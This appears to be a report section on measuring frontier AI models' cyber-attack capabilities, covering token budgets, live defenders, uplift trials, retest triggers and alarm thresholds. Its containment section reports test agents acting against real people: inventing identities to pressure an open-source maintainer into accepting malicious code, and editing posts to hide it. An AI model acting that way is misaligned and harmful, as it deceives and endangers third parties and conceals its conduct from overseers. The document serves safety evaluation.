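*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its 12 successes would have counted as failures, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens. A result is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget. According to Thesis9, AISI similarly cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

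Testers need one fixed budget for comparing models over the years and another that reflects what attackers would spend. Suppose that a gang makes an average of $5,000 from each network it breaks into, and that each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The gang breaks even at a success rate of 168/5,000, or about 3.4%. At 5%, each attempt brings in an average of $250, which is more than it costs, and 30 independent attempts have a 79% chance of at least one success. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore be profitable for criminals. Ruling out a rate of 3.4% with 95% confidence would take 88 runs without a success.

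Scores on the same benchmark can come from different tests. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce real software flaws. In the figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, the best score on its full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset, using OpenAI's own testing software. The models, tasks and tools all differed, so the gap can't be read as progress.

Testers should run the model with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards show what attackers could do if they stole the weights or found a reliable way around the safeguards.

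Testers should also record the target's defences. In Zero Energy, Zorz notes, AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The group includes Credential Guard, which shields stored passwords. The machines also had no patches from September 2026 onwards, and the models started with an unintended foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold, according to Thesis9. Those runs should show whether the models are still weak at getting into a network.

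### Tests with live defenders

AISI said in spring 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but no person or AI system responded to alerts in Zero Energy. When defenders can remove an attacker, the result depends on the attacker's speed as well as its skill.

Suppose that defenders take D hours on average to notice and stop an intruder, and are equally likely to do so in any hour. An attack that takes T hours then finishes in time with probability

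e^(−T/D)

The table applies this to the times AISI measured on Zero Energy.

| Average time to stop an intruder | GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 55% | 81% | 93% |
| 1 day | 17% | 53% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.5% | 15% | 52% |

Against a team that needs a day to respond, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would succeed about three times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. A defended range could therefore still measure progress once models complete every undefended run.

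Real defenders react more to suspicious actions than to the passing of time, so a model that sets off many alerts while experimenting would do worse than the table suggests, and a cautious one might do better by working slowly. Testers should therefore record how many alerts each run sets off. They should also repeat the test with defenders of different quality, because a model that a bank's security team stops within an hour may still be able to steal from a school that has no such team.

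### What people gain from a model

Zorz points out that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A randomised trial could measure this. Testers would give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools and the internet, then ask both groups to attempt the same attack.

Novices and experts need separate trials because their gains affect different parts of the harm formula, H = N × P × h. If novices gain a lot, more people can attempt attacks, which raises N. If experts gain a lot, attacks on difficult targets become more likely to succeed and may do more damage, which raises P and h.

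Such trials have to be fairly large. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed without the model and 25% with it. Testers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raised the success rate only to 15%, they would need about 140 in each. If a trial with 20 novices in each group found no significant gain, that would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't help them. Most experts might succeed with or without the model, so a trial with experts should measure how much time it saves them.

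It is also useful to compare people using the model with the model working alone. If experts using the model do much better than the model alone, tests of autonomous agents understate the danger from skilled gangs. If novices using the model do no better than it does alone, tests of the agent alone are enough to judge how much it helps novices.

With safeguards off, a novice would presumably have completed Zero Energy by typing in the goal and leaving GPT-6.2 Astra running. In a trial with a model this strong, researchers would learn more by testing the parts of a crime that the range leaves out, such as getting past the safeguards, choosing a victim, staying unnoticed and making money from the access.

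### Safety margins and retesting

Models keep improving between a test and the day that new safeguards take effect. If the cyber time horizon doubles every d months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time and a faster, hypothetical one of 2.5 months.

| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.5 months |
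|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.3 |
| 3 months | × 1.3 | × 1.6 | × 2.3 |
| 6 months | × 1.7 | × 2.4 | × 5.3 |
| 12 months | × 2.8 | × 5.9 | × 28 |

Suppose that experts consider a 20-hour horizon dangerous and that six months pass between a test and the safeguards it leads to. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger should be about eight hours. If progress speeds up and the horizon doubles every 2.5 months, the trigger should be below four hours.

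A wide margin means restricting models that are still harmless. Halving the delay to three months would raise the trigger from eight hours to about 13, so fewer harmless models would be restricted. Developers can shorten the delay by testing more often or by preparing safeguards in advance.

The margin protects only against steady growth. Testing on a fixed schedule would miss a sudden gain like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview, so testers should also retest after a new version, a better attack framework, access to new tools or a large price cut. They can save money by starting with the stage where the model was weakest last time. If the model still can't get past it, they can leave the rest of the attack until the next full test.

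Developers can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after releasing it, so the delay L becomes the whole time that people will use the model. During that time, others can train it further and write better software for it. Before releasing weights, a developer should test the model without safeguards, with the best available tools and after extra training in hacking. When a closed model crosses a threshold, open models' lag behind the frontier gives defenders a rough deadline. Running open models on the same range with the same budget shows whether that lag is shrinking.

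Testers still need trends, because a test can show that a model has crossed a threshold but can't be used to predict the crossing months ahead. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the time AISI needed to build Zero Energy, so testers have to start building a harder range before the current one becomes too easy.

Extending the wrong trend can mislead forecasters, though. If the best average on The Last Ones had kept rising as it did between November 2025 and February 2026, it would have reached all 32 steps around the end of November 2026. The first completions came in April 2026, because some runs complete every step long before the average reaches 32. Forecasters would do better to extend the pass rate at each stage and multiply the results.

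### Realism and containment

A realistic test gives the model whatever an attacker would have, including the internet. In July 2026 such testing led to attacks on real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on an existing range and a new one. AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

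In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

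The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff discovered it on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. AISI also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within the permitted limits, but other agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed.

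The incident was a problem for measurement as well as safety. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. This means the later runs were not independent, although the confidence limits above assume that they were.

Other testers had the same problem as AISI. OpenAI (2026) said that two outside partners found its models acting beyond the limits of their tests. According to Martin, the models in most of the summer's incidents across the industry got into real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

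AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most testing. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, the models had no internet access.

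Offline tests are safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The lack of internet access is one reason to accept AISI's description of its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Testers could make offline tests somewhat more realistic by providing local copies of common tools and manuals, and simulated websites and employees for the agent to deceive.

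Better statistics require more test runs, which makes containment harder. At the July rate of ten bad runs in 122, a set of 59 runs would include about five. Newer models may also need closer monitoring. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Governments have begun to publish advice for testers. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials and rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks testers to check that their monitoring works and to verify containment before they resume after an incident.

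### Warnings from outside the laboratory

Tests can miss a threshold because attackers have better tools than the testers, or because the test range is unlike real networks. Real-world measurements provide a check on the tests. The triggers in the table are illustrative and would need tuning on past data.

| Measure | Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful attack | Falls below what a typical small victim is worth to a criminal | Leaves out costs such as laundering the money |
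| Prices in completed exploit sales | Halve for several products within three months | Few sales become public |
| Newly exploited flaws per month | Twice the previous year's average, two months in a row | Rises when detection improves |
| Defenders' backlog | New reports outpace repairs for three months | Includes false and minor reports |

By November 2026, two of these measures gave different results. Google's count of newly exploited flaws, 18 a month up to August, was far above the 2025 average but below the trigger of 21. The backlog trigger, however, would have been met months earlier for the open-source projects that receive Anthropic's reports. Together, these results suggest giving maintainers more help immediately, while there is still time to repair flaws before attackers use them.

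Outside measures usually react late, so they are better for catching what the tests missed than for deciding whether to release a new model.

### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

A small scheme could combine these signals.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Stage pass rates suggest completions within the time it takes to respond | Prepare safeguards and start building a harder range |
| Two completions in 30 runs, at a budget attackers could afford | Limit access to vetted users and test against live defenders |
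| The model beats live defenders, or novices gain a lot from it | Keep the limits and don't release the weights |
| Two outside triggers fire within three months | Retest every widely available model, including open-weight ones |

The choice of two completions in 30 runs depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous and completes 20% of its runs, while the others complete 1%. Suppose also a false alarm costs $200 million in delays and lost business, and a missed alarm causes $2 billion in damage.

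| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Average cost of mistakes per model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One completion in 10 runs | 11% | 10% | $58 million |
| One completion in 30 runs | 0.1% | 26% | $42 million |
| Two completions in 30 runs | 1% | 4% | $10 million |
| Three completions in 30 runs | 4% | 0.3% | $18 million |

Requiring two completions in 30 runs, rather than one in ten, would save an average of $48 million per model. The 20 extra runs would cost less than $10,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median price. Testers can stop as soon as they see the second completion, which would take about ten runs on average for a dangerous model. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, to help testers decide where further runs are worth the computing cost.

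If a missed alarm cost $20 billion instead, setting the trigger at one completion in 30 or at two would cost about the same, $47 million and $48 million respectively. If a missed alarm cost even more, one completion would be the better trigger. That could be true for models with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

The table also assumes that dangerous models succeed fairly often. In the earlier example of a gang that makes $5,000 per break-in, a success rate just above 3.4% is profitable. The rule of two completions in 30 runs would miss a model with that rate almost three-quarters of the time. Telling it apart from a harmless model that succeeds 1% of the time would take a few hundred runs. At $168 each, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, but testers would have to contain the agents in every run.
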